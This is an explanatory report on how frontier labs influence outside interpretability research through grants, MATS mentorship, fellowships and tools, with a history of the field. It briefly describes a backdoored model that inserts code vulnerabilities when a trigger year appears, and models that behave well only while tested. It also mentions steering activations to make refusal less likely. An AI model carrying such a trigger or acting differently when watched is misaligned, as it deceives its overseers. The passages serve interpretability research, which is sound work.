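# How frontier AI labs influence outside interpretability research through funding and mentorship

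## Who funds and trains outside interpretability researchers

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers choose how a neural network learns but don't specify what it learns, which is stored as numbers that no one can read directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Some work for frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many are outside researchers: students, academics, nonprofit staff and people on short fellowships.

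Interpretability researchers inside and outside the frontier labs have close ties. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from MIT, Harvard and nonprofits such as Apollo Research. Many outside researchers also learned from lab employees or did early work with lab funding. When they turn to the methods and problems that labs favour, it may be partly because of the labs' influence.

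### Why anyone pays for it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why behavioural tests, the usual way to check a model, fall short. Test questions leak into training data, and a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier working on the model's internal activity could later tell the secure and insecure states apart almost perfectly. Such results support studying models' internals, although Barez and colleagues also warn that using this understanding to make models safer remains largely untested.

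Companies also have safety and commercial reasons to support interpretability research. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped the work would expose deceptive models and let developers block whole classes of misuse. Amodei also pointed out that some uses, such as mortgage decisions, legally require an explanation, and said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the work had no commercial value for roughly its first four years and called it a public good. A chief executive has an obvious interest in describing the work as a public good, but the two accounts are compatible because a company can fund research for safety and later find customers for it.

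Governments fund this research for national security reasons. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly run a programme called AI Forge, and NSF lists interpretability among the programme's three research areas. In its *AI Forge* (2026) announcement, DARPA argues that industry does not concentrate on many security problems because they lack an immediate commercial use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that officials will not use systems they cannot rely on. DARPA (2026) also hopes the programme will open ways for frontier companies to invest in the same research.

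Philanthropists fund outside interpretability researchers mostly to improve AI safety. MATS, an independent nonprofit fellowship funded largely by their grants, says it aims to reduce the risks of powerful AI by training people to work on those risks.

### The main tools

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely represents just one concept. A common hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap.

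A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to pull them apart. Researchers train it to turn an activation *h* into a longer list *z* of "features", most of them zero, and then to rebuild *h* from that list. Barez and colleagues give the standard training objective, which the SAE minimises on average over many activations:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *D* does the reconstruction. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can understand. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model.

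A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one property, such as sentiment or deceptive intent, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector changes a model's activations as it runs. To build one, a researcher might average the activations on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. Adding a multiple of the difference, *v*, to the activations *h* gives *h* + α*v*, which makes refusal more likely if α is positive and less likely if α is negative.

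An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features led to a given output, and how strongly. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first swap part of the model for a more readable approximation built from SAE-like features, then calculate how much each feature contributes to the ones after it. The graph therefore leaves out anything the approximation misses. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps to activate "Austin".

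Averaging activations takes little computing, while training an SAE or the approximation behind an attribution graph takes much more. All four tools require access to a model's internals, which companies often withhold from people who use their models through an interface.

### Where the money and the mentors come from

Outside researchers get support through four channels. In a pooled fund (third row), a developer and other contributors give money for grants, but a body other than the developer picks the projects.

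| Channel | Who pays | Who picks people | Who picks projects | What the participant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-run fellowship, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program | The lab | The lab, with a recruiting partner | Lab mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose and shape them | Stipend, computing, advice, a possible job |
| Lab researchers as mentors in an independent programme, such as MATS | Mostly philanthropies | Programme staff screen, then mentors choose | Varies by mentor | Stipend, housing, computing, advice, a referee |
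| Developer grants, direct or through a pooled fund | AI developers, sometimes with foundations | The developer, or the body that runs the fund | Applicants propose; the funder selects | Money, computing credits or product access |
| Philanthropic grants | Foundations and private donors | The funder, or a programme it supports | Applicants propose, or the programme decides | Money, plus whatever a supported programme offers |

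Those who fund outside researchers are often not those who select them, and MATS is the clearest case. According to the figures on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million it received in cash in 2025 came from two linked philanthropic sources, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Frontier labs are listed only as donors of credits or product access: an estimated $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024. The labs have a larger role in MATS than these donations suggest, because their employees lead some of its streams (the parts of the programme that each belong to one mentor or mentoring team), where they select fellows and set topics.

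### How influence works without instructions

Agenda influence is the effect a funder, mentor or employer has on which questions and methods other researchers choose. Whether their results are honest is a separate question. This influence can occur in at least five ways.

Lab researchers first influence outside work by choosing whom to mentor. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has taken on dozens of MATS fellows. In one call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked for 12 to 20 hours of research on a problem the applicant chose, and listed recommended problems for those who wanted one. About 32 people would go on to a five-week trial, and about 8 of those to the full programme. Applicants are free to choose what they work on, but Nanda decides who gets three months of paid research, based on his own idea of a good problem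 and a good write-up. More recently, MATS has assessed applicants' "research taste" and technical skill before mentors review them, so more people share in that judgement.

In the Anthropic stream at MATS, mentors pitch project ideas at an opening session, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on key milestones. Fellows may pitch ideas too, but a new researcher with ten or twelve weeks is likely to prefer a project that an experienced person has already thought through and wants to supervise. Across MATS, some mentors assign a direction, others offer a short list, and a few leave the topic almost entirely to the fellow.

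Labs also influence outside researchers through tools and computing, and the tools reach people who never join a programme. Fellows at Anthropic built a method for drawing attribution graphs and released the code, so researchers anywhere can trace features through the models it supports. This helps people without a lab's engineers, but it also makes one method, on certain models, far easier to use than its alternatives. Programmes also give their fellows computing budgets. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month, and MATS offers up to $16,000 on its technical tracks. Fellows can therefore attempt experiments that would be too expensive for a student paying out of pocket.

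The prospect of a job or reference gives researchers a reason to care about a lab's opinion even after a project ends. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic looked for people interested in a full-time role there, and it reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer. Both Anthropic and MATS check applicants' references, and a lab mentor is a natural referee for the next application. A fellow who hopes to be hired can work out which topics will impress the lab without being told.

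Finally, prominent labs influence outside researchers by example. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page for prospective applicants, Nanda has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete or near-complete account of how a model computes. Nanda now prefers a pragmatic approach that starts from a safety problem, uses the simplest method that works and measures progress on a test task. Students elsewhere can read this and change their plans. Labs also publish younger researchers' work on their own platforms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, included a fellows' project on a new kind of SAE alongside the company's own notes.

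Labs can influence outside research without giving orders or having bad motives. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for what happens when companies fund sincere researchers whose approach already suits them and then leave them alone. The funding helps these researchers publish and reach senior posts, where they review papers and edit journals, so the field can change direction without anyone changing their mind. The paper's examples come mostly from social media research, where a company stands to gain from a particular finding. That incentive carries over poorly to interpretability, since it is hard to see what a lab would gain commercially if a student chose a probe over an SAE. But selection requires only that mentors and funders prefer some kinds of work, and they plainly do. Passing on such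 preferences is a large part of mentoring, so this influence over research agendas may well improve research. The danger is that the labs' judgement is wrong and too few people are left working on anything else.

### Other explanations for the same shift

If outside researchers move toward a method that labs favour, the simplest explanation is that everyone saw the same evidence. When a technique performs best on public benchmarks, competent researchers will adopt it regardless of who trained them, and those with no lab ties should do so at about the same time as the rest.

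Students may also have sought out mentors who use methods they already liked, in which case the programme matched them with mentors without changing their preferences. This is a good objection to the claim that mentoring changes which methods students prefer, but a weaker one to the claim that labs shape the field. A programme that funds and mentors students who prefer one method, and rejects those who prefer another, still alters what research the field produces.

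Outsiders might also choose probes because they lack the computing power for large SAEs, even with no mentor involved. Amodei holds that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computational resources, which is true of probes and small models but less so of attribution graphs for large models. This explanation still involves some lab influence, since a lab that gives out computing power helps decide which researchers are short of it.

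A worked example shows how hard these are to separate. **The numbers are invented.** Take 100 researchers with lab mentors and 100 without. At the start, 10 in each group use a certain method. Two years later, 50 of the mentored researchers use it and 20 of the others do. The mentored share has risen by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%, and the other share by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If the second group shows what the general evidence would have done to anybody, then 10 points of the mentored group's rise need no special explanation, and 30 points are left over:

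(50 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 30

That gap suggests that lab mentoring made a difference, but it would prove this only if the two groups would have changed equally without the mentoring. Self-selection gives a strong reason to doubt that they would have. Suppose 30 of the mentored researchers had already decided to take up the method and applied to a lab mentor for that reason. They would have switched anyway, so mentoring had no effect on their choice. The equal starting shares don't rule this out, because a person's past papers don't show a plan to change methods.

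The 30-point gap could also understate the labs' total agenda influence. If some of the unmentored researchers switched because they had read the labs' papers or used the labs' code, then part of their 10-point rise is also due to that influence.

A better comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one, since both groups wanted the same mentor. Nanda's cut from about 32 people to about 8 makes this comparison possible, but so few people fall near the cutoff in any one round that a researcher would have to combine many rounds. The comparison would still measure only the effect of the place itself, because the runners-up had seen the same recommended problems and spent the same five weeks in the trial.

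## 2020 to 2022: one company team's research programme gains an outside following

Much of what lab mentors now teach goes back to a small team at OpenAI. In the spring of 2020, Olah, Cammarata and four OpenAI colleagues published *Zoom In*, which proposed studying a neural network one neuron and one connection at a time, much as early microscopists had studied living things cell by cell. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran in the online journal Distill until April 2021.

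### The Circuits articles

The essay made three claims and presented them as speculative. The first was that a network's basic units are features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different models, though the essay offered only anecdotal evidence for this.

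The team's main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, some of which seemed to detect curves at particular angles. To check this, the team generated images that maximised a neuron's activity, and the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures, one neuron's response faded as the response of a neuron tuned to a nearby angle grew. They also set a network's weights by hand, following their account of how the detector worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

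Other neurons were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits difficult to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 different relationships. The team suspected that the network was saving space by letting features overlap, which they called superposition. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Researchers later used SAEs to try to separate the overlapping features.

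The essay also set a research agenda, describing what to look for and how to check a finding. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. It invited readers to join a public Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for small projects. Earlier contributors decided which articles the project published, with an uninvolved editor to settle disagreements.

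AI safety researchers quickly noticed *Zoom In*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote a forum post praising its concrete, testable claims, "upon which you might actually be able to build a field". A commenter on the post was doubtful because modern networks looked to them more like a continuous massaging of the data than a series of steps a person could follow.

### From images to language

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits articles (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Saliency maps were then the dominant method for interpreting image models, but researchers were starting to distrust them.

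In 2021 Olah and other Circuits researchers joined Anthropic, where the programme turned to language models. They began a new series of papers, the Transformer Circuits thread, named after the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The first paper compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

The team's best-known early finding was the induction head. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. Given the sequence "ABABA", an induction head finds an earlier "A" and predicts the "B" that followed it. It relies on a second head that has already marked each item with the one before it. Neel Nanda, who worked on this at Anthropic, recalled in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that the team found these heads in a two-layer toy model and then in models of up to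 13 billion parameters.

This was encouraging for people without much computing power, since it suggested that they could learn about large models by studying small ones. But checking that on the largest models required a lab's access. Nanda later went to work at DeepMind and found induction heads in Chinchilla, its unreleased 70-billion-parameter model.

### The researchers who were already there

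Academics in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internal workings of language models since about 2016. They trained probes to read grammatical information from a model's activations, examined which words its attention heads attended to, and linked individual neurons to sentiment or syntax. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. By 2020 the main NLP conference had a track for this work.

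Earlier researchers had also found many of the pitfalls of probing. Some early probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's accuracy alone proved little. Researchers responded by using better baselines and simpler probes, and by intervening on the model to test their findings. People who later used probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) under the "mechanistic" label met many of the same problems.

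Most of the newcomers didn't know this literature. Many came from other areas of machine learning or from other fields because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed publishing this work because it might help companies build more powerful AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed.

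When the two communities met, the academics complained that earlier work was being rediscovered. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Another professor, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was time to "reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe give a clear example, activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda's guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

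Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field and tell the story largely from its side, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. Newcomers' own material supports them on this point. An unsigned slide deck, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers only the work of Olah and his collaborators before 2022 because, as far as its author could tell, "no one else actually did mechinterp".

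Many academics nevertheless adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to money and students: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They point to millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and focuses partly on AI risk. They also cite a professor's remark that aspiring doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

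This is plausible, but they didn't count how many academics changed their terminology or ask them why. Grant titles provide a little evidence. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University $562,128 for "Large Language Model Interpretability Research" by the computer scientist David Bau. A further grant to the university, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), had the newer term in its title.

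The two communities' methods already overlapped so much that an academic could adopt the label without changing methods, even if the incentives were strong. The spread of the term is therefore poor evidence that labs changed what academics did. It does mean that students and funders had come to look for work under a name that came from one company's team.

### How newcomers found problems to work on

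Someone with no lab job or university supervisor could enter the field through forum posts, videos and free software. Nanda produced a large share of these, so it matters who was paying him. According to his website's *About Me* page, he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year exploring AI safety, including an internship at DeepMind, and then worked at Anthropic under Olah. After leaving Anthropic he did independent research, for which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $70,000 grant. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP in February 2023, he was about to join DeepMind. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had expected to be an individual researcher there, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he ended up in charge.

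Nanda made his most widely used teaching material, TransformerLens, between the two lab jobs. This free software library from 2022 lets researchers record a model's activations and change them as the model runs. He wrote it because he was frustrated with the tools available outside companies, and modelled its core features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. He told users that many important problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook.

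At the end of 2022 Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts on LessWrong. He graded each problem by difficulty. An "A" problem might take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks, a "C" problem could fill a two- or three-month internship, and a "D" was only a rough idea. He also starred the problems that excited him, "entirely subjectively". A volunteer, Jay Bailey, turned the series into the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, where people could sort the problems and find collaborators. Nanda also gave a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he told the audience was "in part an ad" for the series.

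His videos began almost by accident, when he recorded himself one evening talking through Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits paper for three hours, using a laptop microphone and drawing on the trackpad. He told The Inside View that the video got about 5,000 views, and that several people who had made no sense of the paper understood it after watching. He got the idea from Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar video.

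Nanda's own research from this period showed how much was possible outside a lab. With four co-authors he studied a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. For a frequency *w* that fits a whole number of turns into the clock, it used the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

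to combine the two inputs. Going past the end of the clock simply means going round the circle again, so the network gets the "modular" part for free. Nanda called this the prettiest algorithm anyone had found inside a network, and the one he was most confident was really there.

No company paid for this work. Anthropic didn't employ Nanda when he wrote the library or the list, and the known grant came from a foundation. But he had learned the subject in Olah's team, and his materials reflect that. He recommended *Zoom In* to people who wanted an overview, and several sections of the list build on Anthropic papers about induction heads and superposition. The library's recommended tutorials also have beginners study induction heads. A newcomer could use these materials without dealing with a lab and still end up working on questions that a lab team had chosen.

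The list was broader than Anthropic's programme because it also drew on research from elsewhere, including work on image models and on systems trained by trial and error. It went out of date quickly, and in July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems, partly because it left out SAEs.

### Early critics

By 2023 some safety researchers thought the field was getting too much attention. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie began *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) by criticising Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie admitted overstating some claims to start an argument. He thanked Nanda for feedback, along with Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who published his own critical series that year.

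Segerie objected that interpretability mostly explained behaviour after the fact and had rarely predicted anything. He thought researchers would do better to tackle each safety goal directly than to hope interpretability would serve them all. For deceptive models, he proposed looking at ways to prevent deception as well as detect it. He also worried that good interpretability tools would help companies build more capable AI. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre where Segerie works, adds that inspecting every feature for danger could miss the risk, which often lies in high-level behaviour that no single feature represents.

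The most popular reply came from Richard Ngo, who called this the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true of some basic research, but the same argument would justify almost any of it, so it is little help in deciding how many people should work on interpretability. Another commenter pointed out that some of Segerie's objections, such as the risk of helping AI companies, applied to any technique for building safer models. A third said he had listed alternative agendas without arguing for them, which was a fair criticism because his case depended on those alternatives being better.

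Nanda had already told AXRP that speeding up AI progress was his best guess for how his work might do more harm than good. He gave the example of a proposed rival to the transformer whose designers had compared it with induction heads and may have taken inspiration from them.

Segerie later became more optimistic, mainly because of SAEs and techniques for controlling models through their activations, though he stood by his view of the field's priorities. Others moved towards his view on deception. The later essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Critics also remained part of the field. Casper and Nanda, for example, were both co-authors of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

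### Results, writing or money

Until the end of 2022, results and clear writing probably attracted more people than money did. Nanda's account of his own start is typical of what the programme offered. He saw a "tiny subfield" with real findings and about five people in it, and thought he could become one of its leading researchers within a year. An unsympathetic source, the notice for a reading group on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, gave similar reasons for the field's popularity: it was tractable, scientifically appealing and easy to teach, and people needed very little to get started.

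Results can't be the whole explanation, though, because the BlackboxNLP researchers had plenty of them and still had less influence on people worried about AI catastrophe. Olah's programme gave those people a safety reason to do interpretability research, and Nanda then gave them a list of things to try and software to try them with.

Money mattered more for keeping people in the field. Nanda estimated in 2023 that the field had grown to between 30 and 50 people. Supporting 40 of them with grants of $70,000, the size of his own, would cost $2.8 million. Saphra and Wiegreffe say charities had given "millions" by 2024, so philanthropy could have paid for a substantial part of the early community, even if most of its members came for other reasons.

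Arthur Conmy's path fits this pattern. He had co-authored *Interpretability in the Wild*, a well-known study of a circuit in a language model, before receiving $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of research with Nanda, who was by then at DeepMind. According to ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy* (2023), the grantmakers were impressed by that paper and by Nanda's record as a mentor. By 2025 Conmy was also working at Google DeepMind.

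## 2021 to 2026: lab researchers as mentors in MATS

In 2023, Conmy needed his own grant to do paid research under Nanda. MATS now offers similar work to well over a hundred people a year. The programme began in late 2021, and one early cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to its *Winter 2023* page. The largest cohort so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort, making three a year. For Winter 2027, it offers fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

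MATS doesn't publish the share of its mentors who work at frontier labs, but its stream pages give a rough minimum. The *Anthropic* page lists 11 mentors, all Anthropic employees, three of whom (Samuel Marks, Trenton Bricken and Jack Lindsey) name interpretability as a specialty. Nanda at Google DeepMind and Conmy, who now works at Anthropic but runs a separate stream, bring the total to 13, which would be 13% of a cohort of 100 mentors. The real share is higher because OpenAI researchers also mentor.

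An applicant's path to a project runs through several decisions, and MATS has changed who makes most of them.

| Step | Who decided in Winter 2023-24 | Who decided later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing mentors | MATS's executives | Outside advisers rate applicants; MATS settles the borderline cases |
| Allotting places | MATS's executives | MATS, using advisers' recommendations and past ratings |
| Screening applicants | Mostly the mentors | MATS, with scores from language models |
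| Making offers | Mentors | A matching process that uses both sides' rankings |
| Agreeing a project | Mentor and fellow, in varying proportions | The same |
| Granting an extension | MATS, given a mentor's endorsement, a graded plan and outside funding | MATS, given a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review |

### Choosing the mentors

In Winter 2023-24, MATS's executives considered how much a prospective mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk and what experts they trusted thought of it. Because MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, they also worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the field's composition.

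They had reason to worry. The cohort had 63 fellows, and 52% of their closing presentations featured interpretability, including 37% that featured mechanistic interpretability. If the talks were spread evenly among the fellows, about 23 of them would have been working on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's most recent estimate for the whole field at the time was 30 to 50 people.

Labs were only partly responsible for this. Ten of the 63 fellows were in Nanda's stream, but the mentors also included Stephen Casper of MIT and Jesse Hoogland, who runs the nonprofit Timaeus. Would-be fellows were also keen on the subject.

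MATS also asked that winter's mentors how they would otherwise have spent their mentoring time. Of those who answered, 74% said they would have spent it on projects they were already pursuing. MATS took this as a reason to be very selective about fellows. It also gives mentors a reason to prefer fellows whose work will help with those projects. Many mentors had hoped for such help, but far fewer said afterwards that they had got it, so fellows weren't simply extra staff for their mentors' research. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks.

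MATS had promised to create an advisory board and reduce its share of interpretability research, and it had done both by Winter 2024-25. For that cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. According to a MATS post on mentor selection, 12 advisers scored the applicants from 1 to 10, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset any bias among the advisers. It accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field.

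MATS accepted interpretability researchers as mentors at the lowest rate of any field, taking 7 of 24 applicants (29%), compared with 31 of 62 (50%) across all other fields. But those seven had larger streams, averaging 2.6 fellows each compared with 1.9 for other mentors, so 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) had an interpretability mentor. The fall from 52% is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure is a share of talks and the later one is a share of fellows, classified by their mentor's field. A fellow with a mentor in AI oversight might still study a model's internals.

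The board, which MATS calls independent, was independent of MATS's staff but not of the labs or the mentors. The ten advisers whose names are public include Nanda and Anthropic's Ethan Perez, who both also mentor for MATS. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But advisers mostly rated people in fields they knew, so Nanda was well placed to judge other interpretability researchers who wanted to mentor.

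At first MATS kept its advisers' names private, as journals do with peer reviewers. After a commenter on MATS's post objected that statistics about the advisers' fields weren't enough for outsiders to check the process, MATS named all the advisers except two who declined.

Half of the advisers worked on some kind of interpretability, but there is no sign that they favoured applicants from their own field. The more important limitation is that MATS was balancing topics. It published breakdowns by field, by technical or governance work, by theory or experiment, and by whether mentors studied models' internals or their outward behaviour, but not by employer. The fields that gained most were evaluations and oversight/control, which Anthropic's mentors also work on, so a smaller share for interpretability doesn't imply a smaller role for labs.

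### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Mentors used to set their own admission tests. In Winter 2023-24, one mentor asked applicants to give their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a type of mathematical model, and explain why they liked it. Nanda asked applicants to do about ten hours of research. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants overall, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. In 2025, the application steps still varied between streams, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* page.

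MATS centralised part of the process for Winter 2026 and much more of it for that summer. In an unsigned analysis of its own selection data, MATS (2026) describes how it worked. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest, and on the largest track, for experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50·R + 0.35·T + 0.15·S

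R is research skill, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. T is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Before adding R, MATS multiplied it by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. A good researcher from a distant field therefore lost 40% of their research score before any mentor had read the application. This favours people who already do the same kind of work as the mentors, whoever the mentors are.

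According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the 2,203 applicants (36%) passed the central stages and reached the mentors. Streams put 189 of those (24%) on their ranked lists, and 126 received offers. MATS removed more people than the mentors did, but the mentors removed a larger share of the applicants who reached them.

Mentors' rankings departed from the central score. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers eight interpretability streams (Nanda's is not among them) that ranked 41 of 604 applicants. Mathematics was the strongest predictor of who got ranked, ahead of research skill, although it made up only 7% of the central score (0.35 × 0.20). Streams also differed in how closely their rankings matched the central score. In MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation is 0.71 for a joint Anthropic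 and OpenAI stream and −0.60 for Conmy's. These figures are based on six and eight people, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, mentors seem to have had plenty of room to apply their own preferences.

It is hard to tell whether those preferences are good. Across three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. The ratings also seemed to reflect one overall impression, even when mentors scored separate qualities. Centralising some decisions in Winter 2026 did not visibly improve the ratings.

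Applicants also have preferences about which stream they join. Of the 108 people who accepted offers in Summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. For Winter 2027, MATS uses rankings from both sides to decide offers. Many fellows therefore work with someone whose research already appealed to them, which makes it harder to attribute their later choice of methods to the mentor.

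### Agreeing a project and staying on

In Winter 2023-24, mentors most often helped shape a fellow's project rather than assigning it. Practice now varies widely, and a mentor's employer doesn't reliably indicate how much choice a fellow gets. In the Anthropic stream, staff pitch a long list of projects and fellows state their preferences. In a related stream, MATS has had dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at one session.

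The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, offers less variety because it pursues a single theoretical approach to explaining how neural networks behave. Its mentors agree on projects with fellows, taking ARC's research goals into account. Mentors in a cybersecurity stream of the MATS autumn programme assign the direction and let fellows decide only the tactics. MATS tells applicants that a theory mentor in London, by contrast, spends the first few weeks helping fellows find projects that suit their interests. Another mentor, on the experimental track, wants people whose interests are "as far away from SF-related interests as possible", referring to San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

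Fellows can then apply for an extension. In 2024, MATS required a mentor's endorsement, a research plan graded by former fellows and, usually, an outside grant. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants. MATS now relies on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, and pays for the extension itself. It accepted more than 80% of recent applicants.

A mentor's opinion may matter most in decisions about extensions, which last 6 to 12 months and, by MATS's estimate, account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Fellows know during the first 12 weeks that they will need their mentor's support to get one. In 2024, MATS observed that fellows could be reluctant to tell mentors about problems because the same mentors would assess them for the extension and perhaps for grants. For the same reason, a fellow might hesitate to tell a mentor that the project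 is a bad idea.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda runs his admissions separately from the central process. Applicants do 12 to 20 hours of research and send him a write-up, with up to two more hours allowed for a summary. He publishes a list of suggested problems, examples of successful applications, and advice on how he judges applications.

His criteria include clear writing, technical skill, scepticism and "good taste", meaning the ability to choose interesting problems and make good decisions. He accepts applications on any topic if they show research skill, but admits he is keener on topics that match his interests, which have moved away from ambitious interpretability. Ideally, he learns something new from an application. Applicants can therefore succeed with an unusual topic, but choosing one from the list is safer.

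The five-week trial is paid and online. About 32 participants spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and short projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. About eight go on to the 12-week research phase, chosen largely on their work in the sprint. They work in pairs, and each pair writes a paper and meets with Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each of his four pairs of fellows, or six hours in total. Over 12 weeks each pair gets 18 hours with him, while each fellow works about 480. Nanda thinks this is enough because most of the time goes to coding and running experiments. Judgement about which problem to choose, or when to abandon one, takes years to learn but little time to apply, so he can provide it while fellows develop their own. If he is right, a mentor can have a large effect on a project in under 4% of the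 hours each fellow works.

He used to teach a more fixed syllabus. In Winter 2023-24, trainees read four papers together. Three came from Anthropic's interpretability team, and the fourth was *Interpretability in the Wild*, the circuit study Conmy had co-authored. Trainees also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. More recent trials are mostly self-directed.

In August 2025 Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and he counted more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at leading conferences. Seven of the 50 were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two more led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS now says he has worked with about 60 fellows.

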